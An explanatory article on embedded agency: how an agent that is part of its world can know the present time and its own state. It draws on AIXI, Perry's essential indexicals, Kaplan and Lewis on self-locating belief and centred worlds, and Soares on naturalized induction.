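# How an agent inside the world keeps track of itself and of the present time

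## Agents outside and inside the world they reason about

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People, animals, robots and running computer programs are all embedded agents, because each has a location in the world, is made of ordinary materials, and changes while it thinks. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe a dualistic agent, which is separate from its environment and connects to it only through fixed inputs and outputs. This picture is simpler, and a great deal of good mathematics rests on it, but it takes for granted that the agent knows what time it is and what state it is in at that time, both of which an embedded agent has to find out.

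### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. His mind is big enough to hold the entire game and every other game he might be playing. His world-model, meaning whatever an agent uses to represent how its environment is and how it will develop, can therefore be exact, and he only needs to learn which game this is. Because Alexei is not part of the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom".

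Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent, Alexei, who acts on the universe from outside and observes the result, and another, Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to improve. Emmy has no function to feed inputs into, because the action she takes is itself a fact about the environment. She is smaller than the world she has to model, and both she and other things in that world can change how she thinks.

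Modeling the video game as a function from button presses to pixels also assumes that Alexei's thinking time doesn't affect the game. The function has no input for how long he thinks between two presses, whereas a real arcade game keeps running in the meantime.

### The AIXI formula and its turn counter

The standard formal version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. No computer can evaluate it exactly, but it remains a reference point: *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it as the upper bound of the "universal intelligence" measure, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition on one line:

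$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $k$ is the number of the current cycle, or turn, and $m$ is the number of the last one, the end of the agent's life.
- $a_k$ is the action the agent takes in cycle $k$.
- $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the observation and the reward (a number) that the environment returns in that cycle.
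- $q$ is a program, standing for one hypothesis about how the environment works, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $U(q, a_1..a_m)$ is what $q$ outputs when the agent's actions are $a_1$ to $a_m$.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum includes every program that would produce a given sequence of observations and rewards in response to a given sequence of actions, and weights each program by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The bracket adds up the reward still to come. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs represent planning ahead, in which the agent picks the best action, averages over what the environment might return, picks the best next action, and so on to the end.

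On the last turn, $k=m$, there might be only two programs that still fit everything AIXI has observed. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right. The other is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 3 for going right and nothing for going left. Left scores $1\times2^{-10}=4/4096$ and right scores $3\times2^{-12}=3/4096$, so AIXI goes left.

Time enters this formula only as the subscript $k$, a counter that the agent and the environment share. In cycle $k$ the agent emits $a_k$, then the environment returns $o_k$ and $r_k$, and then cycle $k+1$ begins. The environment does nothing between $r_{k-1}$ and $a_k$, however long the maximisation takes. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call such an arrangement turn-based, meaning that the environment pauses while the agent selects an action, and the agent pauses until the next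 observation arrives. The environment's pause matters because, as Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, an actual agent designed to this specification would compute forever and never act.

AIXI also never has to work out what $k$ is, because its input in cycle $k$ is the history of the previous $k-1$ cycles, and the length of that history gives the turn. This count always matches the world's time, because the world advances only when the agent acts. The order of events is also fixed. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the machine that runs the environment programs as "chronological", meaning that it reads the actions only up to time $t$ before it produces the percept (the observation and reward together) for time $t$.

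A subscript of this sort is a time index, a label for the moment or step of reasoning at which a fact obtains or an agent holds a belief. Textbooks commonly use such labels. *Agents and Environments*, on artint.info, defines time as a set of points $T$ and a percept trace as a function from $T$ into the set of possible percepts, so every percept in the trace has a time. No point in $T$ is marked as the present, and a designer who looks at the whole trace from outside does not need such a mark.

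The turn-based scheme is also used in practice. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) observes that language-model agents still train on tasks, such as coding and mathematics, where "time is frozen" while the model writes out its reasoning. When the environment instead advances at fixed intervals, whether or not the model has finished reasoning, the agent is no longer a function from situations to actions. In the terms of *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), it is a procedure that runs in time.

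### What embedding takes away

Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which agents like Emmy differ from agents like Alexei. Embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Each difference rules out an assumption built into AIXI about time or about itself.

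AIXI's $k$ counts turns, in each of which an action goes out across the agent's boundary and a percept comes in. Without fixed channels across a crisp boundary, there are no definite turns to count. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, notes that a realistic environment might contain nothing that corresponds to "turns" or "observations". Orseau and Ring illustrate how this could happen with an agent that begins as a square patch of cells in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a fixed local rule. As soon as the grid starts running, the line between the patch and its surroundings can blur, and the pattern that matters may drift off its original cells. What the agent has observed so far then depends on where one draws the agent's boundary.

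An agent smaller than its world cannot assume that the truth is among its hypotheses. AIXI sums over every program, whereas Emmy cannot store even one fully detailed model of her world, partly because the model would have to include her. Soares argues that shrinking AIXI until it fits inside the world does not work. A predictor that considers only programs that are below a certain length and run for at most $t$ steps between turns must itself run for more than $t$ steps per turn to check them all. Any world that contains the predictor must then also run for more than $t$ steps per turn, so no such world is among its hypotheses, and it gives probability zero to its own existence.

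An agent that is smaller than its world can also have time steps that differ from the world's. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as an automaton that the environment simulates in a finite region of itself. One round of the agent's input and output can span several steps of the environment. Such an agent could count its own rounds perfectly and still not know how many steps the world had taken, unless it also knew how many steps each round spanned.

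An agent that reasons about itself and improves itself does not stay constant. AIXI learns, in the sense that its history grows and programs that no longer fit drop out, but its policy (the rule that turns histories into actions) never changes. Wyeth and Hutter call it a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. Emmy's policy can change, so a correct belief about how she reasons may be out of date one step later. Self-knowledge also causes a problem because the $\max$ signs in the formula treat the agent's future actions as open. If Emmy knows for certain that she will not take action $A$, the probability of an outcome $B$ given $A$ is $P(B\wedge A)/P(A)=0/0$, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant use this to show how self-knowledge can interfere with choosing.

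When an agent shares its parts with the world, its thinking has physical effects and takes physical time. Soares illustrates the physical effects with the Heating Up game. A box holds ten prizes, and an agent may take one by a simple action or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys everything inside. The payoff depends on both the agent's choice and how much computing the agent does to reach it, and a formula that maps actions to rewards cannot represent the effect of that computing. Orseau and Ring account for time by having the environment carry out the agent's computation. Their definition then needs no separate limit on thinking time, because the environment already determines how much the agent can think.

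The four differences overlap heavily, as Demski and Garrabrant themselves stress; an agent can improve itself only because it has parts to rearrange.

Several recent frameworks include the agent in its own world-model. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, separate models that predict observations from actions, models that predict actions from observations, and joint models that predict the whole exchange. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give their agents beliefs about "universes" that each include the agent, so the agent has to predict its own actions along with everything else. This is real progress on representing the self, but it introduces new problems. Wyeth and Hutter found that one universal distribution predicting both actions and percepts can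 fail in a trivial environment that merely repeats each action back. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the correct replies falls to zero. Such a sequence is a worst case, and whether the agent's own choices would ever produce it is an open question. In all of this work, the agent and environment still move through one numbered sequence of steps, and the agent is given its place in that sequence without having to infer it.

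### A robot with a timetable and no clock

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building has no working clock but has a complete, correct timetable for the day. The timetable lists where everybody will be at each minute, when the lift is out of service, when the cleaners block the third-floor corridor, and where the robot itself will be.

The robot's timetable is a timeless description, meaning that it lists all events and their dates without marking which date is the present. Each entry has a time index, such as 14:00 for the cleaners. The robot can work out from these entries that anything entering the corridor at 14:00 will get stuck behind a floor polisher, but not whether to enter the corridor now. More such entries would not help, for reasons that philosophers of language have studied through words like "I" and "now". MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's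 phrase "views from nowhere" for hypotheses of this type, which describe a world as if from outside it.

Looking around can help the robot find its place in the timetable. If the cleaners come once a day, the robot can work out the time when it sees them. If they come at 10:00 and again at 14:00, it has two candidate times and needs some way to divide its confidence between them. The search also takes time, so a robot that spends six minutes matching what it saw at 14:00 against the timetable will conclude at 14:06 that it is 14:00.

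The first part of the problem is knowing what time it is. Giving the robot a clock is the right engineering solution, but the clock is one more object in the building. It can stop or run slow, and its reading is out of date soon after the robot takes it. A robot that somebody switched off overnight may start up with yesterday's last reading in memory and no sign of the gap. AIXI, by contrast, needs no evidence for its current time step $k$. A theory of embedded agents has to explain how an agent turns a clock reading into a belief about the present, and how it should update that belief while it is busy with something else.

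The second part is knowing one's own state as it changes. Suppose the timetable also covers the robots' internal states, with entries such as "14:00, unit 7: battery at 41 per cent, planning a route to room 310". To use that entry, the robot has to know that it is unit 7, which is not obvious if unit 8 came off the same production line. Learning a world-model that includes the learner, and picking the learner out in it, is called naturalized induction. The robot also has to know that the 14:00 entry is the current one, so the second part depends on the first. Consulting the timetable also drains the battery a little and interrupts the route planning, so the robot's state has changed by the time it has read the entry.

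An agent can still keep track of either itself or the present time without keeping track of the other. A robot with a perfect clock may have a faulty battery gauge and no record of which unit it is. Another may have accurate gauges and its serial number in memory but not know the date after a long shutdown.

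## What a complete description of the world leaves out

A delivery robot with a full timetable and no clock does not know when to enter the corridor, and more timetable entries would not help it. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) gives the best-known argument for this conclusion, using a person instead of a robot. A professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up and goes. He believed all along that the meeting starts at noon, so that belief cannot explain why he moves when he does. He moves because he has come to believe, as he would put it, that the meeting starts now.

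"Now", "I", "here", "today" and "this" are indexicals, expressions whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Perry calls an indexical essential if, when we replace it with another term for the same thing, the explanation of someone's action no longer works unless we add an assumption that reintroduces the indexical.

### Three people who already have the facts

Perry's other two cases are about who a person is and where they are. In the first, he followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. The belief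 "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain equally well why a man stopped if he believed he was Charles de Gaulle.

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world as a whole is like. For example, a hiker is lost in a wilderness he has written a guidebook to. He is standing beside Gilmore Lake and knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake, but he cannot tell whether the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake or one of two others. Two lost campers could accept every sentence in his book and still disagree about where they are.

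The professor's case supports a general argument about timeless descriptions such as the robot's timetable:

1. Before noon, the professor could believe every entry in a complete and correct timeless description without setting off.
2. He sets off at noon, intentionally, because he has come to believe something new.
3. The new belief is not one of the entries, because he believed all of those already.
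4. Further entries would not help. Each would pick out the time by a date or some other description, and he would act on it only if he also believed that the description fits the present moment.
5. So a timeless description is not enough for acting at the right time. The agent also needs a belief about which time is now.

Most of the dispute is about step 4, and much of Perry's paper consists of attempts to get around it. One attempt treats "I" as shorthand for a description the speaker has in mind, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi". But that description would make Perry stop only if he believed that it fitted him. And if he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket, his belief that the bearded philosopher was making a mess would be false, while his belief that he himself was making a mess would still be true.

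Perry can have a belief about himself, under no particular description, without realizing that he is the person it is about. He imagines seeing his own reflection in a mirror at the end of the aisle, taking it for someone else, pointing and saying "he is making a mess". This belief is about John Perry, but it would make him push his cart faster to catch up with the other shopper.

Another attempt allows a belief to be true for one person at one time and false for others. The professor has written "My meeting starts now" on the board. He has believed for hours that this sentence is true for him at noon. He still believes it when noon comes, but the belief doesn't get him out of his chair.

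### Character and content

Perry's own solution is to separate what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, and that state leads each of them to check their own cart. But they believe different things, because each has a belief about a different person.

The distinction comes from the philosopher David Kaplan's work on the meaning of indexicals, which circulated as a typescript from 1977. In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan (1989) gives sentences two kinds of meaning. The content is what somebody says by using the sentence on a particular occasion. The character is the rule that fixes the content from the context, such as the rule that "I" refers to the speaker or writer. Both are functions:

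$$\text{character}:\ \text{contexts}\to\text{contents}\qquad\qquad \text{content}:\ \text{circumstances}\to\text{truth values}$$

A context supplies a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world, which is a complete way things could be. A circumstance is a situation in which we ask whether the content is true. If two people say "I was insulted yesterday" on different days, their sentences have the same character but different contents. If someone says "Today is beautiful" on Tuesday and "Yesterday was beautiful" on Wednesday, the two sentences have different characters but the same content.

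A sentence without indexicals, such as Kaplan's "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077", has the same content in every context. Kaplan notes that such sentences are useful for historical records. Every entry in the robot's timetable is of this sort, so it has the same content at 9:00 and at 14:00. This makes the timetable reliable as a record, but it also means the robot cannot tell from the timetable alone when a scheduled time has arrived.

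Kaplan argues that character matches psychological state better than content does. He imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, whose experiences and brain states are kept exactly alike. Each sincerely says "My brother was born before I was", and only Castor is right. The twins are in the same psychological state, but their beliefs conflict. Kaplan uses an example from Perry to show that character also matches behaviour better. If you and I each think "A bear is about to attack me", we both curl up and keep still. If we both think that a bear is about to attack me, I curl up and you run for help.

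To keep believing the same content, an agent therefore has to keep changing its belief state. As time passes, the professor should go from "The meeting will begin" to "The meeting is beginning" to "The meeting has begun", and Perry matches these beliefs with preparing, moving and apologizing. If the professor loses track of time, he doesn't make these changes. Rip Van Winkle wakes after twenty years in the same belief states he fell asleep in, and most of his beliefs, including that he is a young man, have become false. The robot switched off overnight is in the same position.

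### Two gods and the centred world

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, explains the same cases with one kind of object of belief instead of two. Lewis treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds where it is true, and a property as the set of all possible individuals that have it. Every proposition has a matching property, that of living in a world where the proposition is true. But many properties, such as being on the sixth floor of a library or being at noon, match no proposition, because some inhabitants of a world have them and others do not.

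Lewis proposes that believing something always means ascribing a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Someone who believes that it is noon ascribes to himself the property of being at noon. On this view, beliefs about the world are a special case of beliefs about oneself.

To show that propositions alone are not enough, Lewis describes two gods who live in the same world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something new, even though he already knew every true proposition.

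Some philosophers would reply that there is a proposition the gods don't know. There might be a second world exactly like theirs except that the two gods have changed places, and perhaps neither god knows which of these worlds is his. Lewis answers that even if a god knew which world was his, he could still fail to know which of its two mountains he was on.

The example for time is an insomniac who lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978, wondering what time it is. He knows where he is and that he spends the whole night awake and wondering. Lewis explains what the man doesn't know by treating the believer as a brief stage of the person. The stage at 3:49 a.m. can correctly ascribe to itself the property of belonging to a man who lies awake all night without ascribing to itself the property of being at 3:49.

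Lewis's properties correspond to sets of centred worlds, an idea he credits to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine's example was a cat that wants to reach a roof and fears a dog. In a world with many similar cats, one may be safe on a roof while another is in a dog's jaws, so the cat can neither want nor fear that world as a whole. It wants to be one of the safe cats. Quine therefore paired each world with a marked point in space and time, and Lewis suggests marking an inhabitant instead. The problem here involves both self and time, so it is convenient to mark each separately. A centred world is then a triple $(w,i,t)$, where $w$ is a possible world, $i$ is an individual in it and $t$ is a time at which $i$ exists.

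In this notation the argument about timeless descriptions becomes a short proof. A complete and correct description of the world narrows $w$ down to a single world $w^*$ but leaves the individual and the time open. Someone who has only the description is left with the set

$$D=\{(w^*,i,t):\ i \text{ exists at } t \text{ in } w^*\}.$$

The belief "my meeting starts now" corresponds to

$$N=\{(w,i,t):\ i\text{'s meeting starts at } t \text{ in } w\}.$$

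The description implies the belief only if every member of $D$ is also in $N$, which would require everybody's meeting to start at every moment. The professor at eleven o'clock is in $D$ but not in $N$, so the description does not imply the belief. The same holds for any self-locating belief that is true at some centres of the actual world and false at others. If the robot counts each minute of the day as a possible present and does not know whether it is unit 7 or unit 8, a perfect timetable still leaves $2\times1{,}440=2{,}880$ centred worlds that it could be in.

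Lewis thinks that decision theory stays almost the same after this change, except that the agent assigns probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds. To show why the agent has to do this, he borrows Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, from an earlier paper by Perry. Lingens has worked out that he is in either the Main Library at Stanford, where the exit is downstairs, or the Widener Library at Harvard, where it is upstairs. He has also read that each library has one lost amnesiac in it.

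| What the two amnesiacs do | If Lingens is the one at Stanford | If Lingens is the one in Widener |
|---|---|---|
| Both go down | He gets out | He stays lost |
| Both go up | He stays lost | He gets out |
| Stanford goes down, Widener goes up | He gets out | He gets out |
| Stanford goes up, Widener goes down | He stays lost | He stays lost |

Each row represents one kind of world. In the top two rows, a good outcome and a bad one occur in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart, so no ranking of worlds can capture what Lingens wants. If he is 70 per cent confident that he is at Stanford, he should go down. That 70 per cent is a probability about his position in the world.

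Lewis grants that Perry's scheme of states and contents works as well as his own and objects only that it is more complicated. Both agree that an agent with only true propositions about the world would lack something it needs. Lewis also insists that this is not a flaw in the propositions, just as a portable map without a dot marked "location of this map" does not misrepresent the countryside.

### "Thank goodness that's over"

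Twenty years earlier, the logician Arthur Prior had made a related point about feelings in *Thank goodness that's over* (1959). He observes that a person who says these words after something unpleasant is not thanking goodness that it ends on Friday, 15 June 1954, even if he says them on that day. Nor is he glad that the end coincides with his remark. Prior asks why anyone would thank goodness for that. The person could have known the date a week earlier, when there was nothing yet to be relieved about.

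Prior's example often appears in a debate about time itself. In 1908 the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart distinguished two ways of ordering events. The A-series orders them as past, present and future, and the B-series orders them only as earlier and later. Two claims are easy to run together here:

- **Tensed beliefs are indispensable.** An agent that acts at the right time needs beliefs about what is past, present or future, and no belief about dates can replace them.
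- **Reality is tensed.** Besides the facts about which events are earlier than which, there are further facts about which events are past, present or future.

One can accept that tensed beliefs are indispensable and still deny that reality is tensed. When the professor believes at 12:00 that the meeting starts now, his belief is true if and only if the meeting starts at 12:00, a dated fact that the timeless description already contains. Altshuler's *Agency and the A-Series* attributes this position to the philosopher D. H. Mellor, who holds that tensed beliefs are usually true and cannot be reduced to any others, but that the facts that make them true are tenseless. To catch a train at 5 p.m., one must believe at 5 p.m. that it is now 5 p.m. In Mellor's view, evolution gave us such beliefs because creatures that could not do things on time would not have survived.

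The timeless description can include the belief, in an entry such as "At 12:00 the professor comes to believe, correctly, that his meeting is starting". Reading this entry at eleven does not put the professor in the state it describes, just as reading about hunger does not make anyone hungry. So he lacks the belief at eleven even though the description leaves out no fact.

This reasoning would prove too much if it were applied to "I". The shopper cannot do without the belief "I am making a mess", so if an indispensable "now" showed that one time has a special feature of presentness, an indispensable "I" should show that one person has a special feature of being me. Perry considers a related view, on which some propositions are accessible only to one person or at one time. He has no decisive argument against this view, but he believes in a common world and does not think his cases force him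 to give up that belief. Lewis treats Prior's relief the same way, using the example of his own relief at finishing a year's graduate admissions. He wants to be located after the end of the chore, and the stage of him that sits by the fire that evening is located there.

Altshuler defends tense by replying that this defence considers only beliefs. Desires and intentions also lead to action, and they can do so only because they represent their objects as future. Altshuler concludes that if reality contains agents, it also contains past, present and future. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the tense involved is a direction within mental states and requires no flow of time. A timeless description could list a desire that represents its object as future, along with the desire's date, so Mellor's side can apparently accept most of this argument. Reality may still be tensed for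 other reasons. Separately, La Vine (2016), in *Prior's thank-goodness argument reconsidered*, objects to reading Prior's paper as a deductive proof. An embedded agent needs tensed beliefs whichever side is right about time.

### The case against essential indexicals

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), and Ofra Magidor, in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), deny that Perry's cases reveal anything special about "I" and "now". They think the cases are examples of a puzzle that philosophers have discussed since Gottlob Frege in the nineteenth century. A person can accept a sentence that uses one term and reject the same sentence with a different term for the same thing. An admirer of Cicero who hears that Tully is next door will stay where he is unless he knows that Tully is Cicero. Swapping one name for the other ruins the explanation of his behaviour, even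 though neither name is an indexical.

This is a good objection to using the replacement test by itself. But a timeless sentence can remedy the admirer's ignorance and not the professor's. Once the admirer believes "Tully is Cicero", he goes next door. If we tell the professor that noon is when the cleaners pass his office, he still moves only if he believes that they are passing now. Lewis's gods already know every identity that can be stated without indexicals and are still ignorant, so the argument from a complete description does not depend on the replacement test.

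A sceptic can object that the gods know every true proposition only if propositions are sets of worlds, as Lewis defines them. On a finer definition, a god might know a fact when he thinks of it in one way but not when he thinks of it in another. That may be right, but the way of thinking he lacks is the one he would express with "I", and a description written for both gods could not give it to him.

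Cappelen and Dever also deny that an action requires an indexical belief. On their view, François might duck simply because he believes that François is in danger, wants François to be safe and is able to duck. He need not also believe that he is François. Whether an agent could work this way is partly a question about how to build one.

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, a revision of a 1990 paper, Millikan (2021) accepts that the thoughts in Perry's cases are essential to action but denies that they are indexical. To understand an indexical, an interpreter must find its referent from the context. If a postcard reads "I am having a good time now" and the signature and postmark are illegible, the reader does not know who had a good time or when. But nobody has to work out from context who is thinking their own thoughts. Millikan calls her mental term for herself "@RM". It works like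 a name, since it refers to the same person every time, and it is special only because of its connection to her abilities to act.

This seems right for "I". In *Now*, a paper on reasoning systems, Ismail uses Kaplan's definitions to reach the same conclusion. If a language of thought is private to one thinker, its "I" has the same referent in every context, so the character of "I" is a constant function. The argument does not carry over to "now", because one thinker has thoughts at many times. Ismail accepts that action needs something indexical but would place it in the interaction between reasoning and acting, outside the language in which the agent stores its beliefs.

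Millikan thinks that even "now" is no exception. A beaver slaps the water with its tail to signal danger, and the time of the splash represents the time of the danger. She argues that when the professor thinks that the meeting is now, the time of his thought likewise represents the time of the meeting. She compares this to a full-size drawing, in which one centimetre stands for one centimetre without being an indexical. In *Now-thoughts*, Romdenh-Romluc (2021) tentatively suggests that many thoughts we express with "now" similarly register that an event is present without picking out a time and describing it, much as "It's raining" does not describe any object called "it".

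These proposals change the account of what the professor gains at noon, but the argument about timeless descriptions still holds. A timetable entry represents 14:00 by a numeral, whenever anyone reads it, while a splash represents its time by happening then. On Millikan's account, the robot needs an internal state that occurs at the right moment, and another timetable entry would not provide one. The disagreement is over whether to call that state indexical. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he gave the phrase in 1979.

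### Building a robot that can refer to itself

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) ask, as designers, what a robot needs in order to adopt goals, reason about how to reach them and act on its plans in an unpredictable environment. They begin with a chess program that chooses its moves by reasoning. The program has to distinguish the current position from possible later ones, but it needs only the present tense ("The position is B") and an order of positions to do this, not a term for the present time. A robot that reasons about how long physical processes take needs terms for times in general, and with the present tense it can then define "now" as "the time it is". No description could define "now", because each instant would require a different description.

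The argument about "I" bears on Cappelen and Dever's suggestion. Suppose the designers give the robot no "I" and build in a description that fits it, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed". Its goals concern whatever robot fits this description, and its beliefs about that robot move its own body. Ismael and Pollock agree that such a design could work in a narrow environment that the designers know in advance. Elsewhere it would be brittle, because the robot places everything it perceives relative to the first type 17 robot. If it learned that nothing fits the description, all its judgements about where things are would lose their support at once.

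Even while the design works, the robot cannot use the description to find its own body, because it needs to know where things are relative to that body before it can learn anything by looking. Its designers therefore have to wire perception so that objects automatically appear relative to it. In effect, the robot has a term that refers to it whatever it believes about itself, and "I" works the same way. If Lingens woke up believing about himself everything that Elvis Presley believed about himself, his "I" would still refer to Lingens.

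Planning gives the robot further uses for a term that refers to itself. The robot must learn what it can do, so it has to distinguish its own attempts to move an arm from cases in which the arm merely moves. It must also remember what it did before and what happened as a result. Ismael and Pollock describe an agent with cameras fixed in the corners of a room, reasoning hardware on the ceiling and robot hands that ride on electric carts. Its vision needs no "here", because the cameras never move. It still has to find out which hands it controls, by matching the movements it senses from within against those it sees. It also has to represent itself when it plans to recharge, because the plan is to recharge itself.

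The conclusion applies only to flexible agents with goals about themselves, and it assumes that they reason with internal symbols. Ismael and Pollock also argue that "I" cannot refer to the body and may refer to nothing, but the case for giving agents the term does not depend on this. An agent can have the term and still know little about itself. Lingens can use "I", "here" and "now" correctly even when he wakes up not knowing who he is, where he is or what time it is.

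### The view from nowhere

Demski and Garrabrant take their phrase for hypotheses like the robot's timetable from Thomas Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which asks how a person can combine his own perspective with an objective view of the world that includes him. Each of AIXI's hypotheses instead outputs the agent's own observations and rewards, which AIXI can compare directly with its experience.

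A hypothesis about a world that contains the agent might specify every cell of a grid at every step, with the agent somewhere among the cells and no part of the grid labelled "what I see now". The agent then needs self-locating beliefs to learn as well as to act. Suppose one timetable has the lift out of service at 14:00 and another has it running all day. If a robot finds the lift working, that counts against the first timetable only to the extent that the robot believes it is 14:00. Demski and Garrabrant therefore list building world-models that suit an observer within the world as an open problem of embedded agency.

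An agent can keep track of itself by adding a marker for its own situation to the view from nowhere. Ismael (2011), in *Précis of The Situated Self*, describes a mind that uses an internal model as a traveller uses a map. The model represents how the world is, with the agent's own situation as a free parameter, like the red dot that shows readers where they are on a map. The dot on a street-corner map can stay fixed, but an agent that moves and changes has to keep working out where its dot belongs, using observations it can interpret only if it already has some idea of where the dot is.

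## How an agent finds itself and its moment in a model of the world

Knowing its position helps an agent only if it also has a model of the world. An embedded agent has to learn both the model and its own position in it from the same observations. This task, called naturalized induction, is a harder version of a problem that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964, in which the learner is outside whatever it is learning about.

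### Solomonoff's prediction problem

Soares presents Solomonoff's problem as a guessing game. In each turn the environment outputs one bit, and the agent, which has seen all the earlier bits, first states a probability that this bit will be 1. The environment $M$ can be any Turing machine that writes its output in order and never goes back to change it. If $M_t$ is the bit in turn $t$ and $A_t$ is the agent's probability for a 1, the agent's score against $M$ is

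$$S_M(A)=\sum_t \big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big].$$

In each turn, the agent receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, an agent that always answers ½ loses one point per turn. An agent that gives 99 per cent to the right bit loses about 0.015 points, and one that gives it zero loses infinitely many points.

An agent could score well against any single machine by having that machine's output built in. The full problem therefore covers all machines at once and gives simple ones more weight:

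$$SI(A)=\sum_M 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A),$$

where $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits it takes to specify $M$ to a fixed universal machine. The weights shrink with length partly because long explanations are so numerous. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits, so a typical long one can have only a tiny share of the total.

Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor for this problem, starts with these weights, discards every machine whose output conflicts with the bits so far, and predicts using the weights of the rest. If the remaining machines are a 5-bit machine that prints a 1 next and two 7-bit machines that print a 0, their weights are in the ratio 4:1:1, and the predicted probability of a 1 is ⅔. No computer can do this in full, but Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions converge to the true probabilities for any computable source. AIXI adds actions and rewards to the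 same scheme.

An agent in this game never has to find itself, because whatever the machine prints is by definition what the agent observes.

### Soares's three open questions

A naturalized version of the problem would need a score like $SI$ for agents that are part of the environment. According to Soares, nobody yet knows how to define the set of environments, the measure of success or the weighting.

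Averaging over all Turing machines makes little sense, because almost none of them contain the agent. Restricting the sum to those that do requires a definition of "contain". One could search a machine's operations for the agent's exact program, but the definition would have to include machines in which the world interrupts that program between two steps or stops it for good. It should also recognise the same computation in a different form, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function. Finally, the set of machines has to include the real world, whatever its physics turns out to be. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid the search by choosing in advance which algorithm simulated by the environment is the agent. This defines embedding exactly, but an agent inside would still have to work out which part it is.

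Accurate prediction is a poor measure of success for an agent that can change what it sees. A delivery robot that parks facing a blank wall will predict its camera images almost perfectly while learning nothing about the building. Soares asks whether an agent should score better for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings easier to predict. The environment can also change the agent's internals, so the system making predictions in the afternoon may differ from the one that made them in the morning.

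The weighting should again favour simple worlds, but it is unclear how to measure simplicity if the possible worlds are not all Turing machines. It is also unclear how an agent should take its own existence into account. Soares notes that Orseau and Ring's definition, in which the environment carries out the agent's computation, does not help here because it assumes a distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the environment.

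### A predictor that rules out its own existence

These questions don't arise for Solomonoff induction because it is larger than any of its environments. Soares argues against shrinking such a predictor to fit inside its world. Suppose, for example, that an inductor considers only machines that have descriptions shorter than 20 bits and run for at most 1,000 steps between turns.

1. There are up to $2^{20}-1$ such machines, or about a million.
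2. To make a prediction, the inductor has to run each of them for up to 1,000 steps, which can take it a billion steps per turn.
3. The inductor is part of its environment, so the environment carries out all of those steps between turns, along with everything else that happens.
4. The environment therefore runs for more than 1,000 steps per turn, and the inductor never considers it.
5. The same is true of every environment that contains the inductor, so it gives probability zero to its own existence.

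No evidence can correct this, because updating multiplies the old probability by some factor, and zero times anything is zero. Raising the limit doesn't help either. With a limit of a billion steps, for example, the inductor itself could need $10^{15}$ steps.

The argument shows that none of the inductor's hypotheses is true, but its predictions can still be good. A crude model of the corridor may be enough to predict when the cleaners come. But if no hypothesis contains the inductor, none can mark the inductor's position. Soares concludes that embedded agents must reason about environments they cannot compute, and that this requires a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of calculations one has not carried out.

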